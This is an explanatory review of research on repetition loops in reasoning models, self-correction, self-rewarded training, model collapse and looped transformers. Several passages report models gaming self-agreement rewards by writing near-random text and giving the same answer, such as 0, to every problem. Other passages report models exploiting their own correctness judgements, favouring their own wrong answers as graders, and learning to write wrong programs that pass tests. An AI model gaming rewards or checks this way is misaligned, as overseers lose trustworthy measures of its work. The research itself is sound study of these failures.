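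Penalizing repeated tokens can hurt accuracy, because correct reasoning also has to repeat digits, variable names and ordinary words. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured how three such penalties affect the accuracy of the R1-trained Qwen model with 7 billion weights, at temperature 0.6. The repetition penalty rescales the scores of tokens already used, the presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from them, and the frequency penalty subtracts more with each use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first three tests contain mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

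| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 91 | 38 | 43 |
| Repetition | 86 | 87 | 26 | 49 |
| Presence | 90 | 90 | 42 | 48 |
| Frequency | 79 | 44 | 13 | 37 |

The frequency penalty, which grows with repetition, does by far the most damage. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes the same dilemma for users, because penalties strong enough to suppress loops also spoil formatting and fluency. It evaluates a sampler called DRY, which penalises a token only if choosing it would extend a copy of earlier text. With the default settings, the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy, from 0.8 for two tokens to about 70 for ten.

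DRY restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk so that a model can still write lists and data records that repeat a layout. Chen and Wang show that this exception also lets some loops continue. If a loop never has more than six tokens between such marks, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3, and a token with a probability above about 99.85 per cent remains locked. In their tests of freely generated text, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between marks.

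Their remedy is to count how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring the marks. The penalty starts at 0.8 on the second occurrence and triples with each further one. By the sixth it is about 65, which exceeds the strongest preference for a loop that they measured, about 38. Adding this rule to DRY reduced loops in 1,800 structured texts from 167 to 34, and none of those 34 ran to the length limit. DRY's own penalty lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Without that penalty, the counting rule preserved accuracy and left one text in 1,800 running to the limit, but the models produced fewer new items when writing lists.

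### Detecting a loop from hidden states

Reading the network's hidden states makes it possible to intervene only when the model seems to be looping. Xie and colleagues train a small classifier for each model they monitor. They collect 1,000 chains of thought, split them at blank lines, and mark a passage as repetitive if it is almost identical in meaning to a recent one. They label everything from the start of sustained repetition onward as part of the loop. The classifier learns to predict these labels from a weighted sum of the hidden state's values at each blank line.

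The classifier scores each passage as the model finishes it. After two repetitive passages in a row, or five if they are very short, the software cuts the text, adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem, and lets the model continue, usually for 4,000 more tokens. The detector adds at most about 0.4 per cent to the running time.

Under greedy decoding, the procedure shortened three R1-trained models' answers on GPQA-Diamond by 39 to 57 per cent, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. At temperature 0.6, where loops are rarer, it shortened answers on four tests by about 1 to 27 per cent, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

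The new attempt after the cut is needed to preserve accuracy. On GSM8K at temperature 0.6, cutting alone lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 90 to 78 per cent, and the new attempt brought it back to 90. The model must therefore have been heading towards the right answer in many of the chains that the software cut. Similarly, on MATH-500 at this temperature, only 22 per cent of the passages after the apparent start of a loop were repetitive, compared with 90 per cent under greedy decoding. The procedure saves tokens but does not help the model solve more problems. Some models also fell into a new loop after the cut, though the smaller budget soon ended it.

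Xie and colleagues call the models "self-aware" because their hidden states contain information about the loop. The experiment shows that a separate classifier can find this information, but not that the model uses it. A model that continues to loop apparently does not use it.

### Warning before a loop begins

Recognising a loop that is already running is fairly easy. In *Circular Reasoning*, simple classifiers told looping from normal hidden states with an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Predicting a loop is harder. The researchers apply such a classifier to each sentence, which gives a score x that rises as the hidden states come to resemble those in a loop. A single high score means little, so they keep a running total, called a cumulative sum:

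Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal text. Scores below r reduce the total, but never below zero, so a long stretch of normal text cannot hide a later change. Suppose r is 0.2, the alarm threshold is 1.5 and the total starts at zero.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
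| 5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The total passes the threshold at the fourth sentence, but the alarm goes off only once the total has stayed above the threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model. This keeps brief spikes from triggering it. If three sentences are required, the earliest possible alarm comes at the sixth sentence.

Across eight reasoning models, the detector warned of 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before they began. It raised a false alarm in 24 to 34 per cent of normal answers. Without the waiting rule, it caught 72 to 86 per cent of the loops, but false alarms rose to between 40 and 62 per cent.

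These rates come from test sets with equal numbers of looping and normal answers, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector caught 74 per cent of loops and raised false alarms on 24 per cent of normal answers. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers looped, it would raise 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones. An alarm may justify a closer check, but cutting off the answer each time would do more harm than good.

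The researchers also tried to stop loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer, either at the early warning or after a sentence had repeated three times. Given up to 4,000 more tokens, the models finished their reasoning in 66 to 88 per cent of cases when the instruction came at the early warning, and in 58 to 82 per cent when it came after the third repetition. A model counted as finished if it wrote the marker that ends its reasoning, even if its answer was wrong.

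### Changing what the model attends to

Systems can also weaken the influence of earlier repetitions without cutting the text. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers in a KV cache for later tokens to use in attention, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. When memory is short, some systems keep only the entries that have received the most attention. During a loop, these tend to be the entries for the repeated words, so the system discards the varied text that might help the model get out of the loop.

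*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stops loops by removing the repeated entries. It checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses to a very small size, and a run of steps in which the top token has a probability above 90 per cent. It intervenes if at least two signs are present and the repetition persists. It then keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually contain instructions, along with a sparse sample of the older text and some recent entries from outside the loop. If the loop soon returns, it keeps fewer recent entries.

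The tests used two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion weights, and prompts designed to cause loops. (Xu and colleagues also call this test set LoopBench, but it is different from the other LoopBench.) Some prompts told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat. Without the intervention, 93.5 to 100 per cent of answers looped, even when the model kept its whole cache. The intervention reduced this to between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent. Timing mattered, since removing entries all the time still left 80 per cent of answers looping, and using only high probabilities to time the removal left 35 per cent.

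However, an answer counted as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, and the loop rate does not measure whether the shorter answers were correct. In a separate test on questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the full cache, so it did not harm ordinary answers there. The intervention requires access to the network's memory, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have. It can't help with loops whose wording keeps changing, because the three signs may never appear.

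### Restarting before the mistake

If a model is stuck because of an early error, removing the later repetition leaves the error in place. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a thinking trap as the first wrong assumption that the rest of a chain of thought depends on and that later checks fail to correct. Another language model found such traps in 89 per cent of 484 wrong answers by four reasoning models. These traps can occur without any repeated text, so the detectors described above would miss many of them.

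Their remedy uses a second model, with 4 billion weights, that reads the reasoning and predicts which paragraph the trap begins in and how likely the first model is to still reach the right answer if it continues from a later point. To train the second prediction, the researchers sampled 36 continuations of each chain of reasoning and counted the correct ones. If the predicted chance is at least 60 per cent, the software leaves the reasoning alone. Otherwise it deletes everything from the trap onwards and lets the first model try again. If the chance is 10 per cent or less, it also raises the temperature or adds a request to rethink the problem from the beginning.

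The point where the software cuts the text affects how often a restart succeeds. With the 20-billion-parameter model, restarts from just before the trap reached the right answer in 17.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.7 per cent for restarts from the later points where the model had checked its work. This fits the earlier example in which even a teacher model got stuck after reading too much of its student's confused text.

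The overall gains are smaller. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across five mathematics and science tests. In the middle column, a separate scoring model chose the best of four answers.

| Model | Average of four answers | Best of four | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 48.9 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| R1-trained Qwen, 8 billion | 64.5 | 66.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 67.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
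| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.2 |

Restarting helps the 8-billion-parameter model but slightly harms the largest one, probably because it discards reasoning that was nearly right. Restarting also used 31 per cent more tokens than the four ordinary answers, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. On four of the tests, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 73.1 per cent when the cut was always made three-quarters of the way through, and 73.9 per cent when it was made at the predicted position. Predicting the position helped the smallest model more, raising its score at least 2.3 points above that of any fixed cut.

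### Agents that use tools

Ordinary software sends an agent's requests to tools and returns the results, so it can compare each request with the previous ones and intervene after, say, three identical requests in a row. Some repetition is legitimate, as when an agent keeps asking whether a long job has finished. Comparing the replies as well doesn't reliably separate waiting from being stuck, because "not finished yet" may be the correct reply many times. A separate limit for waiting, with a pause between requests, handles this case better. The check can also miss an agent that is stuck but varies its requests, for instance by changing one word of a search each time.

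A turn limit catches such variations because it counts every turn, whatever the agent does. But the number of turns is a poor measure of cost, since the model usually rereads the whole history each turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 2.6 million tokens in total over 50 turns and about 10.1 million over 100, almost four times as many. Reusing the KV cache can make this rereading much cheaper. A spending cap limits the cost directly, although the last turn can exceed the cap if the software checks it only between turns. Several agents working at once need a shared cap.

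Stopping an agent can leave a task half done, with some files changed and others not. Restarting it from an earlier point is riskier than restarting a chain of thought, because the software can restore the earlier text but can't take back an email or a payment. An agent that no longer has a record of the payment may make it again.

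## What happens when a model judges or trains on its own output?

The cheapest way to look for mistakes in a model's answer is to ask the model to check its own work. Developers can also train the model on its own verdicts or its own text. Self-checking works well when checking an answer is easier than finding one, but is unreliable otherwise. Training a model to agree with itself often raises accuracy for a few hundred steps and then ruins it. A model trained on its own text gradually loses whatever was rare in the original data, unless developers keep some of that data in the training set.

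### When a second look helps

A model that rereads its answer learns no new facts about the question, but checking the answer may be easier than producing it. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. If the question is who wrote an obscure novel, checking is no easier than answering, because the model relies on the same memory for both.

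A model's check of its own answers is useful only if it doesn't fail on the same questions as the answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its check approves 57 of those 60 answers. If the check also approves 8 of the 40 wrong answers, 57 of the 65 approved answers are right, or 88 per cent. If the model's misconceptions lead it to approve 36 of the wrong answers instead, only 57 of 93 are right, or 61 per cent, which is barely more than the 60 per cent it gets right without the check.

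### Self-correction in 2023

In *Self-Refine* (2023), a model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The same model does each step with a different prompt and needs no further training. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains level off after a few rounds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several reported successes of self-correction had depended on external feedback. In those experiments, the model stopped revising once its answer matched an answer key, so it could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The table shows the percentage of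 correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, with key | Two revisions, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key alone can explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If the model picked at random among its untried options whenever the key marked it wrong, two retries would correct half of the wrong answers and raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 in the table. Without the key, asking the model to review its answer often led it to another option that looked relevant but was wrong.

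Huang and colleagues found two other reasons why self-correction had looked better than it was. The first was that it had been compared with methods that used less computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem and produced nine responses in total, they scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, but a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2. The second was a weak starting prompt. On a writing task with many requirements, *Self-Refine* had reported an improvement from 44 to 67 per cent, but its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1.

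### What newer models gain

Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs answers and how often it spoils them. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the chance that revision corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. After revision, the share of right answers is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model's initial accuracy is a, and revision corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d. Revision then raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is larger than ad. The more accurate the model is at the start, the larger c must be relative to d. A model that starts at 90 per cent must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

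*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without external feedback. The results are much more favourable than those from 2023, especially on SAT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SAT and on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
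|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

When the models revised their answers on SAT, they changed at most 2.1 per cent of all answers from right to wrong. The highest figure on the other reasoning tests was 13.25 per cent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the BBEH questions above. Revision also corrected 12.75 per cent of its answers there, so its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, although about a quarter of its answers changed between right and wrong.

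Further rounds would not have helped it much. If c and d stay the same, repeated revision brings accuracy to c/(c + d), wherever it starts. For Claude Haiku, with c = 0.20 and d = 0.38, that limit is about 34 per cent. For Mistral on SAT, with c = 0.50 and d = 0.06, it is about 89 per cent. Real rates may change from round to round, but *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction settles into a stable state across various tasks and models. It attributes this to falling uncertainty in the model, which does not guarantee that the answers are correct.

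Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers in each BBEH subtask. Subtasks with easier-to-check answers tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). But they compared revised answers with a single first attempt, not with a vote over several attempts using the same amount of computation. Some of the gains on harder-to-check tasks may therefore come from the extra computation, as Huang and colleagues found for debate.

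It isn't clear whether stronger models are better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected their errors more often than stronger ones, which made deeper errors. Stav and colleagues' results only partly support this. On the open-ended BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9 per cent of its errors, while the weaker models corrected between 14 and 24 per cent. On SAT, however, Gemini 3 Pro made few errors and corrected all of them, while Mistral corrected half of its errors.

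*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both when models criticize their own output and when they correct it using outside references, but the gains are more stable with the references. Models can also be trained to revise better, and according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this training often relies on rewards that a program can verify. A model that later corrects itself without help may therefore have learned to do so from external feedback.

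### Models that prefer their own text

A model that grades several answers tends to favour its own, which researchers call self-preference bias. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from unjustified preference by using questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of that preference was justified. But when they answered incorrectly, they were also more likely than weaker models to favour their own wrong answer.

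Self-grading is therefore least reliable when catching an error matters most. Models showed less bias when they wrote out a long chain of thought before giving a verdict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks, which usually have no answer key to distinguish a justified preference from a biased one.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it tries and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned a high reward. Developers of reasoning models usually reward answers that match a known solution. If they don't have one, they can sample many answers to the same problem and reward those that agree with the majority. This works at first because the majority answer is right more often than a single sampled answer.

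Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the method to a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, sampling 32 answers per problem. At its peak, the model solved about twice as many problems on unseen tests as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy essentially matched the peak reached by training with real solutions. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with real solutions kept improving the model. The reward jumped suddenly when accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

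*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel. It received the full reward both times because all of its sampled answers agreed.

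The drift towards certainty is easy to calculate for a single problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) considers training that gives the majority answer a reward of 1 and penalises moving away from the current model, with strength β. Fully optimising this objective multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would rise to 64, 83 and 93 per cent over three complete rounds. Actual training steps move the probability in the same direction, but less far. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100 per cent.

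Their experiments mostly confirm this. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already favored. Greater confidence can still be useful, because it makes a model choose its top answer more consistently. In another test, training helped the model solve two problems it had not trained on, even though the highest-rewarded answers to the training problems were mostly wrong.

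He and colleagues compared five such rewards, and each encouraged its own kind of bad answer. Rewarding a text's total probability made answers too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or a measure called self-certainty degraded more slowly. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

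Some models collapse faster than others. In another comparison, a base model with 1.5 billion weights gave almost no correct rewards by step 200, while the rewards from a model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed more than 80 per cent correct throughout the run. Models that lasted longer also improved more when He and colleagues later trained them with real solutions. How long a model lasts before collapsing may therefore be an easy test of how well its confidence matches its accuracy, although this evidence comes from only seven models.

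*Co-rewarding* (2025) tries to delay the collapse by rewarding a model when its answers to a question match its answers to a rephrased version. On three Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights, this kept the majority answers stable, while ordinary voting declined sharply. But a model that answers 0 to everything would still give matching answers after any rephrasing. The reward remains tied to the model's own answers, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says of similar safeguards.

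### Why more problems can make it worse

More training data makes collapse more likely here, although it usually makes a model more robust. He and colleagues trained copies of the same model for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems. The copies trained on at most 128 problems remained stable, and those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Majority voting is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small set of test problems, and a model adapted this way to 40 problems did not collapse.

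Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation that starts from problems with two possible answers. If training samples three answers per problem and p is the probability of one of the two, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero at p = 0, 0.5 and 1, which are fixed points. The one at 0.5 is unstable, so on a single problem in isolation, the model drifts towards whichever answer it already gives more often.

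Now suppose that N problems share a network, and that some of its weights move all the answers in the same direction, such as a general liking for the answer 0. The weights specific to one problem receive only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared weights collect the signal from every problem. While the model is undecided, a small shared bias strengthens itself. Once the preferred answers have probabilities above about 79 per cent, the bias shrinks again. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

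N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared weights' effect, and G is ln(0.096/F), with F computed from the initial confidence. If δ is 0.01, λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers a 60 per cent probability, the critical number of problems is about 660. At 55 per cent it is about 340, so a less confident model collapses with fewer problems.

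In a small network trained this way, removing the shared effect prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The formula is less reliable for forecasting, because the shared effects in real networks change during training. Predictions from the network's initial state underestimated collapse and were right no more often than a rule that always predicts it. A bonus for varied answers stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but the instability moved to another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered.

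### A bell curve that learns from itself

A model can also degrade without any reward, by learning to imitate its own output. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a bell curve with variance σ², fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood fit sets the new centre to the samples' average and the new variance to their average squared distance from that centre.

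1. The average of 100 samples misses the true centre by a random amount, whose variance is σ²/100.
2. The samples lie closer, on average, to their own centre than to the true one. Their measured variance is therefore too small, by σ²/100 on average.
3. The expected new variance is σ² − σ²/100, or 0.99σ². The next round again multiplies it by 0.99.

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original. A few runs with a large variance pull this average up, and in a typical run only about 13 per cent remains. Each round also moves the centre of the curve at random, so the lost spread reappears as error in the curve's position. After 100 rounds, the centre is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

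Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. A few runs grow very wide, which keeps the expected variance constant, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36 per cent of its original value after 100 rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1 as the rounds continue.

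Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappear first. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, and a model that learns only the frequencies in those samples can never produce it again. Later generations lose more and more variety, until their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

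### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a language model of 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the model's perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28, meaning it became worse at predicting the next token. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, the deterioration was minor.

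The models' output became more typical of what the first model would have written, as the theory predicts. Later models also produced some strange text that the first model would almost never have written, because errors accumulated from one generation to the next. The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss of rare text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it dropped unlikely ones even before sampling error did.

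Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away old data. They trained series of small language models, starting with children's stories, and either replaced the training data with each generation's output or added the output to the existing data. Every series got worse when the data was replaced, but adding the output kept the error level or lowered it for every model size and at both sampling temperatures tested. Adding the output worked less well for images of faces, where the error still grew slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

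The difference follows from simple arithmetic in a series of linear models, where each new batch of synthetic data adds some random error. If the batch replaces all earlier data, the full error is added every time. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the squared error stays below 1.65 times the first model's, however many rounds are run. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's, including an intermediate case in which each round uses a larger dataset generated entirely by the latest model.

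| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with more data each time | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger dataset slows the growth of error, but here the original data limit how large the error can get. That limit is still higher than the first model's error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, because most of the accumulated data are synthetic.

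Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues raised a stronger objection in 2024. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the model. The error can still be bounded. Suppose we estimate an average from data of which 1 per cent comes from a model whose values are too high by 1. Our estimate will be too high by 0.01, however much data we collect. With a hundred samples, a random error of about 0.1 would hide this, but with a million, random error falls to about 0.001 and the synthetic data cause most of the remaining error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob's group uses it to mean one that stops shrinking. The second problem matters more to developers who expect more data to produce better models.

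Later work has looked for conditions that keep the loop stable. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data each round needs. For the bell curve, if round t uses 100t² samples, the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of the original, but the hundredth round alone needs a million samples. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that generations of simple linear networks can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading, but it leaves open whether the result extends to the nonlinear networks that people use.

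### Forecasts that change their own data

A predictor can also influence its future training data without writing any of it. If an app forecasts a traffic jam, drivers take other roads, and the app later learns from the lighter traffic that its forecast helped to cause. Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in 2020 and gave a condition under which repeated retraining converges. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how quickly the slope of the training loss changes with the data and the model, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single model if ε is smaller than γ/β. For example, suppose the average outcome is 1 plus half the forecast, and retraining sets the forecast to that average. With squared error,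 β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the forecast converges to 2. That forecast matches the average outcome it helps to produce, but another forecast might have led to a better outcome.

### Synthetic data that pass a test

Self-generated data are much safer to train on if something outside the model determines which examples to keep. He et al. describe several systems that work this way. LADDER trains a model to solve integrals and checks each solution numerically at sample points. In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and a computer runs the code to find the correct output. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems translated into a formal language, in which a program can check every step of a proof. These checks, rather than the model's confidence, determine the reward.

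The advantage comes partly from answers being easy to check, even when the model checks them itself. He and colleagues trained two small models on a puzzle called Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged whether its own expressions were correct. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, as the model learned to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the number of correct solutions kept rising. The method was sensitive to the wording of the checking prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both.

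He and colleagues argue that external checks stay equally reliable as models improve. This holds for a proof checker, but less well for tests that sometimes pass bad work. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If 5 per cent of a model's programs are correct, about 84 per cent of the accepted programs are correct. On harder tasks, where only 0.5 per cent are correct, this drops to about 33 per cent, even though the tests' error rate hasn't changed. Training may then teach the model to write more of the wrong programs that pass. Even a perfect proof checker establishes only that a proof fits the formal statement, which may be a bad translation of the original problem.

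A filter also doesn't restore variety. It can remove wrong solutions, but if the model has stopped producing an unusual correct method, the verified data won't include it.

### How much external feedback is needed?

A small share of original data can stop a model from collapsing. In the bell-curve example, if 10 of the 100 samples in every round come from the original curve, each round keeps only nine-tenths of the centre's previous displacement from the original. The expected variance settles at about 95 per cent of the original instead of falling towards zero, and the centre typically stays within about a fifth of a standard deviation of where it started. This agrees with the minor losses that Shumailov and colleagues saw with 10 per cent of the original text, although they followed one small model for only a few generations. Ten per cent is not a general threshold, and by Dohmatob's argument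 the remaining synthetic data can still limit how good the model becomes.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop self-rewarded training, so that the model stays at its peak. But a stopping rule cannot raise the peak, which on DAPO was only 75 per cent of the final performance with real solutions. Going further requires external feedback in the reward itself for as long as training continues. This feedback is inexpensive where a computer can run the tests or check the proofs. For an essay or a medical judgement, it still has to come from people or real outcomes, which is slower and more expensive.

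## Does feeding a network's state back into itself make it more capable?

The loops in the previous section revised finished answers or changed a model's weights. A loop can also run inside the network, before the model writes a token. Running the same layers several times lets a network solve problems that those layers cannot solve in one pass, mainly ones that need many steps in a row. But it doesn't help the network store more facts, and each repetition takes as much computation as new layers would. When researchers give ordinary networks the same amount of computation, most of the advantage disappears, although some recent looped designs keep part of it.

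This is plain feedback, not strict self-reference. The layers receive their own result, but no description of themselves.

### Running the same layers again

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass a hidden state for each token through a stack of layers. In a looped transformer, some of the layers run more than once:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t loops, x is the input, and f is the repeated block of layers, which uses the same weights in every loop.

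The network has to receive the input x in every loop. If f is a contraction and x is only its starting state, every x leads to the same fixed point, so the final state doesn't depend on the input. For example, repeating the rule "h becomes 0.5h" converges to 0 from any start. The rule "h becomes 0.5h + x" converges to 2x, which depends on the input but not on the start. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in a language model, adding the input in every loop and starting from random numbers.

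### What extra steps make possible

The number of layers limits how many steps a network can perform one after another. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what certain circuits of fixed depth can compute. Most experts believe that such circuits, if kept to a reasonable size, cannot track the positions of five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles, though nobody has proved it.

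A loop avoids the limit if the number of repetitions can grow with the problem. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. The first loop joins direct connections into routes of length two, the second joins those into routes of length four, and so on, so ten loops cover routes of up to 1,024 connections. The model in the proof needs only one layer, but its hidden state must grow with the number of points, and its attention covers later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike a language model's.

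According to the primer *Looped Transformers*, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues went further in 2023 by showing that a fixed set of layers in a loop can imitate a general-purpose computer. Such results establish that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A written chain of thought also gets around the limit, since every new token starts another pass through the layers.

### Deciding when to stop

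One way to end the loop is to run it until the state stops changing. Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, solve directly for a state h* that satisfies h* = f(h*, x), where f is the repeated layer and x is the input. An equation solver can often find h* in fewer steps than applying f repeatedly.

The fixed point also lets training use fewer computing resources. Adjusting the weights requires calculating how h* responds to small changes. For example, x might change slightly in a network where every quantity is a single number.

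1. Let s be the change in h* per unit of change in x.
2. Let a be the slope of f with respect to h, and b its slope with respect to x.
3. Both sides of h* = f(h*, x) must change equally, so s = as + b.
4. Therefore s = b/(1 − a).

For the rule 0.5h + x, a is 0.5 and b is 1, so s is 2, which matches the fixed point at 2x. The calculation uses only the final state, so the computer doesn't have to store the earlier ones. The calculation fails if the state never settles.

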